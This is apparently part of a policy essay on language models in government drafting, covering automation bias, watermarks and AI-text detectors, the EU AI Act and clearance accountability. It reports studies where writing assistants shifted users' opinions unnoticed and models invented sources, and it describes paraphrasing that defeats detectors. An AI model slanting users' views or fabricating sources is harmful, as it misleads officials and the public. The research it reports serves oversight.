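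The evidence that officials trust machines more than people is weaker than the term "automation bias" suggests. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's. The 1,345 participants in the last experiment were civil servants. They may have been unusually wary, because the experiment took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefit.

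People's experience with AI also affects how much they rely on it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some of them with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those who knew nothing about it tended to distrust it, and those who knew most were more balanced. The participants were members of the public, so the study is only a rough guide to how intelligence officers behave.

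Neither experiment used text from a language model, and someone who trusts a machine no more than a person will still pass on its errors if they accept advice from both too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of AI errors more directly. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in half of the advice that one group saw. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group with sound advice. The training evidently did not fully protect the doctors, though the trial did not test whether a colleague's bad advice would have done as much harm.

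### When the model changes the author's mind

The person who drafts a paper is also its first reviewer. A section head who has come to share a model's slant is less likely to notice it.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text in favour of social media, and others had one that suggested text against it. The posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. The assistant used GPT-3, a very old model, and people may hold firmer views about their own field than about social media.

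*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 2,582 people, found that most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence on their attitudes.

A 2025 experiment with executives is closer to corporate staff work. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders describe it in the Harvard Business Review article *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*. More than 300 managers and executives looked at the recent share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and forecast its price a month later. Some then discussed the question with colleagues while others consulted ChatGPT, and all could revise their forecasts. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and confident and their forecasts got worse, while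 those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

The change in optimism is more informative than the change in accuracy, because everyone was forecasting the same company and one surprising month could make optimistic forecasts look right or wrong. Newer models may also give more careful answers about share prices. But the experiment shows that an executive who consults only a chatbot may miss warnings from colleagues, who can frown at a forecast or mention having lost money on the same shares.

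### Rarer errors and unknown cases

Better models should invent fewer sources, but reviewers may miss a larger share of them, because people are worse at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

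At the same rates, a ministry's reviewers would miss an average of 3.5 papers with an invented source if 50 in every 100 had one, and 0.3 if only one did. The ministry would still be much better off with the model that invents fewer sources, but a reviewer who had seen 99 clean papers would be less likely to catch the invented source in the hundredth. Airports keep baggage screeners alert by projecting images of fake weapons onto scans. A ministry could similarly plant a false reference in an occasional draft, see which level of review caught it, and remove it before the paper reached the minister. No published experiment appears to have done this with a real decision chain.

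The known cases are a poor guide to how often review fails, because they include only errors that somebody exposed. Deloitte's report was public, the police report leaked, and Tromsø's proposal affected thousands of parents. A confidential submission to a minister has no outside readers to find its errors. Errors that review catches, such as an invented source that a section head deletes before a paper goes to more senior staff, don't become news either.

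The known cases also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. A reader can look up whether a cited book exists, but can't check in the same way whether a choice of options is slanted. AlgorithmWatch gives the example of the tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the figures, and found that several chatbots suggested the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch says the connection can't be proven, and officials could have come up with such a simple formula on their own.

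People cited nonexistent sources long before AI models could generate them. In *The Mystery of the Phantom Reference* (2017), Anne-Wil Harzing describes a nonexistent article, "The art of writing a scientific article", which nearly 400 academic papers had cited. The publisher Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference, and many of them apparently forgot to delete it from the template. Most of those papers had at least one author, a reviewer and an editor, none of whom removed the reference.

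## Can readers be told which parts a model wrote?

Readers of the West Midlands police report, Deloitte's first report and the Tromsø proposal had no notice that a model had supplied some of the content. An obvious remedy is to tell them. Provenance marking means any record or label that shows where the words and claims in a paper came from, including from a model. It can take four forms, shown here for the bridge paper:

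| Form | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of AI use | "The drafter used Copilot for this paper" | Was a model involved? |
| Drafting record | The prompts, the model's drafts and each official's changes | What did someone ask the model to do, and what did people change? |
| Technical mark or detector result | A hidden watermark, or a score from Pangram | Did a model probably choose these words? |
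| Link from a claim to its source | "May fail within five years (engineer's report, page 23)" | What does this claim rest on? |

The minister benefits most from the link to the source, because a model's involvement is weak evidence about whether the bearings will fail. The drafting record is more useful to the director, who could use it to see whether the section head told the model which option to favour, and to anyone who later investigates a mistake. Watermarks and detectors help when nobody has declared whether a model was used, or when somebody doubts the declaration.

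### Hidden marks in the wording

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can repeat the sorting and count the green tokens to detect it.

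If a share γ of the vocabulary is green each time, a person who knows nothing of the key will use about γ*T* green tokens in a text of *T* tokens. The test measures how far the actual count *G* exceeds that:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*).

If half the vocabulary is green, a human author would use about 200 green tokens on a page of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). If the page has 260, *z* is 6, which would happen by chance on about one human-written page in a billion.

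The result weakens quickly when people and models share the writing. If an official rewrites half of the page, the count drops to about 230 and *z* to 3. One in 740 human-written pages would score that high, so an office that tested 10,000 of them would wrongly suspect 13 or 14. A single sentence of 25 tokens would have a *z* of only about 1.5, which around 7% of human-written sentences reach, or roughly one on every page. A watermark can therefore show that a model probably wrote much of a page, but it can't reliably show which sentences the model wrote.

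Watermarks survive editing better in long documents. In a follow-up study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect the watermark after people had paraphrased the text, but they needed about 800 tokens on average.

Official prose is hard to watermark because a watermark needs places where the model could have chosen a different word. In a paper about a road bridge, for example, a model has little choice but to write "Transport" after "the Secretary of State for", whether or not the watermark favours that word. Standard paragraphs on legal powers and equality duties leave almost as little choice.

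Detection is also harder when a paper passes through several offices. Suppose a section head drafts an options paper with one company's model and the minister's office rewrites it with another's. The rewriting weakens the first model's watermark and may add a second, so a test may identify the model that polished the prose and miss the one that proposed the options.

### Detectors

Detectors such as Pangram don't need a key, so they also work on unmarked text. Emi and Spero, who work for the company, describe Pangram's training in their technical report (2024). They paired each human document with a model-written text of similar length on the same topic. They then looked for human documents that the program wrongly flagged, and added these to the training material with new model-written counterparts. The program learns which habits of phrasing separate the two groups, including many that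 nobody has listed.

Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago independently tested Pangram, two commercial rivals and a free program in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). Pangram very rarely flagged human text as AI or missed AI text. Only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5% of human texts without missing much more of the AI text. At that rate, false alarms would account for only one or two of the 260 documents in the *Telegraph*'s count.

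Even if a detector has a low error rate, a large share of its flags can be wrong when few papers are model-written. Suppose a ministry checks 2,000 papers with a detector that flags 95% of model-written papers and 0.5% of human-written ones. If models wrote 200 of the papers, the detector flags 190 of them and 9 written by people, so about one flag in 22 is wrong. If models wrote only 20, it flags 19 of them and 10 written by people, so about a third of the flags are wrong.

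Jabarian and Imas used texts such as news articles, reviews and résumés, and no independent test of detectors on ministerial submissions appears to exist. Detectors may wrongly flag such submissions as AI-written. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*, found that seven older detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors relied mostly on how predictable the wording was. A limited vocabulary makes wording more predictable, and a ministry's house style has much the same effect. Pangram works differently, and its makers report no such bias, but an office should test it on papers from before 2022 before accusing anyone.

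Rewriting can also defeat a detector. Krishna and colleagues, in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (2023), reduced one older detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6% by running the text through a paraphrasing program. When they instead searched a log of everything the model had written for passages with a similar meaning, they found 80–97% of the paraphrased texts and wrongly matched only 1% of human ones. A ministry that runs its own drafting tool could keep such a log, but it would miss anything officials generate on their own phones.

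### European law and the internal memo

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires hidden marks in AI output. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

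The law gives separate duties to providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Providers must add a machine-readable mark to the text their systems generate. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) says that AI summaries need this mark but translations and grammar corrections do not. A ministry that builds a drafting tool and puts it into service under its own name is itself a provider.

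Internal documents are exempt from marking only if the output is strictly technical, goes only to a limited set of professionals inside the organisation and provider, and stays there, with safeguards against leaks. An engineer's maintenance instructions might qualify, but an options paper about closing a road to lorries probably would not, because it isn't strictly technical.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply with the EU AI Act. The code requires watermarks on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. The code's other main method, according to IPTC (2026), is digitally signed metadata. This doesn't work for plain text because the metadata is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email.

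Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks. Until February 2027, when the code requires these tools to work together, someone with an unlabelled paper may have to try each company's tool. This is a problem for confidential submissions, which officials shouldn't paste into a company's website. The Commission wants detection tools that can run on isolated networks, but treats this as an ideal.

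Article 50 doesn't require a visible label on internal memos. Deployers must label AI text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and under the guidelines, an organisation's internal texts don't count as published. The guidelines also exclude a consultant's AI-edited advice to a client on complying with the law. So a supplier may have to mark the summary of the engineer's report invisibly, but Article 50 doesn't require the director to tell the minister that a model wrote the summary.

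If the ministry later publishes the paper, it needs a label unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Commission requires people with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and at least check the facts, so a spelling check or a cursory approval does not count. Any substantive AI change after sign-off cancels the exemption. Ministries could usefully adopt that rule for clearance, since a plain-English rewrite in the minister's office can turn "likely to fail" into "will fail" after everyone else has approved the page.

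Outsiders will have trouble checking whether these reviews took place. Freshfields notes that the code requires deployers to document their review arrangements and name the person responsible, but not to record each review.

### What governments ask of their own staff

Elsewhere the rules range from bans to leaving the matter to individuals. Irish departments said in August 2026 that civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from the media or from TDs, who are members of the Irish parliament (Hosford 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). The rule clearly covers the final text, but it is less clear whether it covers an official who has a model summarise the file and then writes the answer by hand.

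The New Zealand Ministry of Defence has required staff to get a deputy secretary's approval before they use AI-generated information in its work. This puts a senior person's decision on record, but the rule would be hard to sustain in an office where half the drafters use a model every week. The country's defence force, a separate body, relies on staff declarations instead.

Canada's Treasury Board likewise tells federal staff, in its *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, to identify AI-generated content. Australia requires most federal agencies to publish a statement of how they use AI. The statement may help citizens judge an agency, but a minister can't use it to tell which parts of a particular paper a model wrote.

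The UK Ministry of Defence has appointed senior officers for responsible AI, but Thomas reported that it keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents. So if the ministry discovered a serious fault in one of its models, it couldn't easily list the papers affected.

The UK Ministry of Defence disclosed AI use in a large project in 2024. A minister told parliament that AI was helping to analyse more than 8,000 responses to the Strategic Defence Review, totalling over 2.2 million words, according to Army Technology's *UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome*. But officials refused to name the program, and the same outlet's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed* reports their reason, which was that naming it would probably harm strategy development and operational capability. Readers could learn that a model had helped to condense the responses but could not look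 up how well it summarises minority views.

New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation (2026) answered a request about AI by pointing to explanations on page 8 of one published report and page 3 of another. Without such notes, an office may have no way to find out later whether AI wrote a text. When someone asked Britain's National Archives how many of the information requests it receives come from AI, it replied that it had no way of knowing.

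### Drafting records and the right to see them

A drafting record can provide details that a declaration leaves out. If the minister's page doesn't mention heavy traffic, the prompts and drafts would show whether the model dropped it, the section head deleted it or the director asked for a shorter page. The Home Affairs Committee might have learned about Copilot much sooner if the police force had kept such a record with its operational plan.

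These records may become public. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, from the ICO, the British regulator of information rights, says that freedom of information law covers what staff generate with AI for work, if the authority still holds it. The law has exemptions, including some for policy advice, so a requester may not see the drafts.

Officials who expect their records to be published have a reason to keep fewer of them. A prompt such as "make the case for new bearings" would be embarrassing in a newspaper, even if the director had asked for that. In Britain, it is a crime to delete a record to avoid releasing it after someone has requested it, but routine deletion before any request may be lawful. Automatic logging would protect the record better than asking each official to save it, but officials might then move their franker questions to their own phones.

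### A source for every claim

American intelligence analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific judgement depends on one. The note identifies who produced the source, its date and page, and how to retrieve it. These rules are in *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

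Endnotes should point to the most original suitable source. If a reader who opened the source wouldn't see its relevance, the analyst has to explain it. Analysts also describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its age or possible bias. The directive strongly encourages a short statement about all the sources together, covering their weaknesses, where they conflict and which matter most to the main judgements. For the bridge, it might read, "The five-year estimate rests on one inspection. Nobody has measured lorry traffic since 2022."

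This would have made some of the errors described in the last section harder to make. An intelligence manager who had to cite an original source for the West Ham match would have looked for a fixture list. The directive also keeps background reading out of the endnotes, which would probably have excluded the invented book that Deloitte later replaced with a real chapter.

In a crisis, analysts can send a product without full sourcing, but they must reissue it with the sources within 30 days. When a source might disappear, the agency has to keep a copy of it for at least a year.

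A linked source may be real but not support the claim, as happened with Terry Carney's article in the Deloitte report, and somebody has to open it to find out. Endnotes also can't show that the director left out an option. The directive removes sourcing from products intended for public release, so outside readers, who exposed many of the known errors, would have no sources to check.

A newer standard, ICS 206-01, extends the system to AI. It supplements Directive 206, from January 2015, and the Federation of American Scientists lists both publicly. Federal News Network reports that the version signed in December 2024 covers how analysts should cite generative AI. According to Pangea Research, which publishes guides to open-source intelligence, analysts have to give enough detail for readers to judge what the tool contributed, because a different model version or prompt can produce a different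 answer.

Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard* quotes one of the standard's examples, which names the AI platform and gives the full prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. The prompt shows what the analyst asked for, but the reader still needs the *National Geographic* article to check a sentence about the city's history, so citing the model can't replace citing its source.

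### The price of admitting it

Declarations depend on people making them, and experiments suggest that honesty costs them trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Their 13 experiments involved more than 5,000 people, and the roles they tested included supervisors and subordinates. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives some of the results:

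| Who disclosed AI use | Whose trust fell | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| A professor, for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm, in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

Rewording the disclosure or making it mandatory didn't prevent the loss of trust. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann argue that trust fell because people saw using AI as a less legitimate way to do the job.

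Being found out is worse. In an article for the University of Arizona, the two researchers write that later exposure erodes trust even more than disclosure does. Whether hiding pays therefore depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosure costs an official *d* in trust, exposure costs *c*, and the chance of exposure is *p*, an official who cares only about trust will disclose when

*pc* > *d*.

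If being caught hiding a model's use harms an official twice as much as disclosing it, disclosure is in the official's interest only when the chance of being caught exceeds 50%. That may be realistic for a public report that thousands of people will read. For a confidential memo with a 5% chance of exposure, being caught would have to do more than 20 times as much harm as disclosure. Many officials are more honest than this calculation assumes, but a disclosure rule then leaves them worse off than their less scrupulous colleagues.

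Courts have tried to deter careless use of AI. In August 2026 the president of Ireland's High Court issued a direction warning that lawyers could face sanctions, including costs, if AI leads to fake citations, according to The Irish Times' *Lawyers could face sanctions including costs if AI leads to fake citations* (2026). Courts have an advantage over ministries because the opposing side has a strong reason to look up the cases. A finance ministry that opposes new bearings might check the bridge paper's sources in the same way, but few of the minister's papers have such an opponent.

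Readers may be right to lose trust, since a clear memo is weaker evidence of understanding when a model drafted it. But it is unfair for a section head who used Copilot to fix the grammar to lose as much trust as one who never opened the engineer's report. Schilke and Reimann measured trust in the person, which doesn't show whether readers became better at telling good work from bad.

### Do labels improve decisions?

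There is little direct evidence that labels make AI-written text less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages changed views by about the same amount in all three groups. The biased writing assistants in the previous section also swayed the people who used them, even when the researchers warned them.

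Together with Schilke and Reimann's results, this suggests that a label may reduce trust in the drafter without protecting the minister from a slanted text. The studies used different people and tasks, so nobody has shown both effects in one office. A persuasive message may also be correct, and then accepting it does the reader no harm.

Labels can mislead readers about the papers that lack them. Suppose officials used a model for 50 papers out of 100 but declared it on only 20. A director who assumes the other 80 were written without a model will be wrong about 30 of them. Pennycook and colleagues found a related problem with news. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without a warning. But if every paper carries the same label, it no longer helps the director decide which one to check.

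More detail might make labels more useful, though Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) note in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* that there has been little research on this in news. For staff work, a good label would probably identify the risky step. "AI may have contributed to this paper" is too vague for a minister to act on, but "A model cut this from forty pages, and nobody has compared it with the original" would be a reason to send the paper back.

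### Who answers for a cleared paper

A label can also shift blame. If the section head writes "AI-generated, please verify" at the top, responsibility for checking seems to pass to a director with less time, and then to a minister with even less. None of the government rules above allows this. They either hold the official responsible for the text, as in British ministries, or require a senior person to approve it.

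In practice, it is easy to lose track of who is responsible for a cleared paper, because so many officials contribute to the decision. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In Britain the minister answers to parliament for the decision, whoever drafted the paper, but this doesn't settle which official should have noticed that "may" had become "will".

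Company boards face a similar question. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and suitable experts. A model is none of these, so the protection presumably depends on the person who presented the paper. If the paper carried a note that nobody had checked the model's figures, directors who approved it anyway would find it harder to show good faith. Directors might therefore be more careful, or managers might leave the note off.

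Blaming the last person to edit or approve a text can be unfair. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A section head who must approve thirty AI-drafted papers a week could be in this position. The manager who set that workload, or who chose a model without testing it, may deserve more of the blame.

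Clearance would assign responsibility more clearly if each signature covered a stated check. For the bridge paper, the section head could confirm that every claim matches the engineer's report, finance could confirm that it has checked the costs, and the director could confirm that no serious option is missing. If the minister then read "will probably fail" where the engineer had written "may fail", the ministry would know whose check had failed. Initials in a margin commit an official to almost nothing, but with stated checks, an official who had not opened the report would have to sign a false statement to clear the paper.
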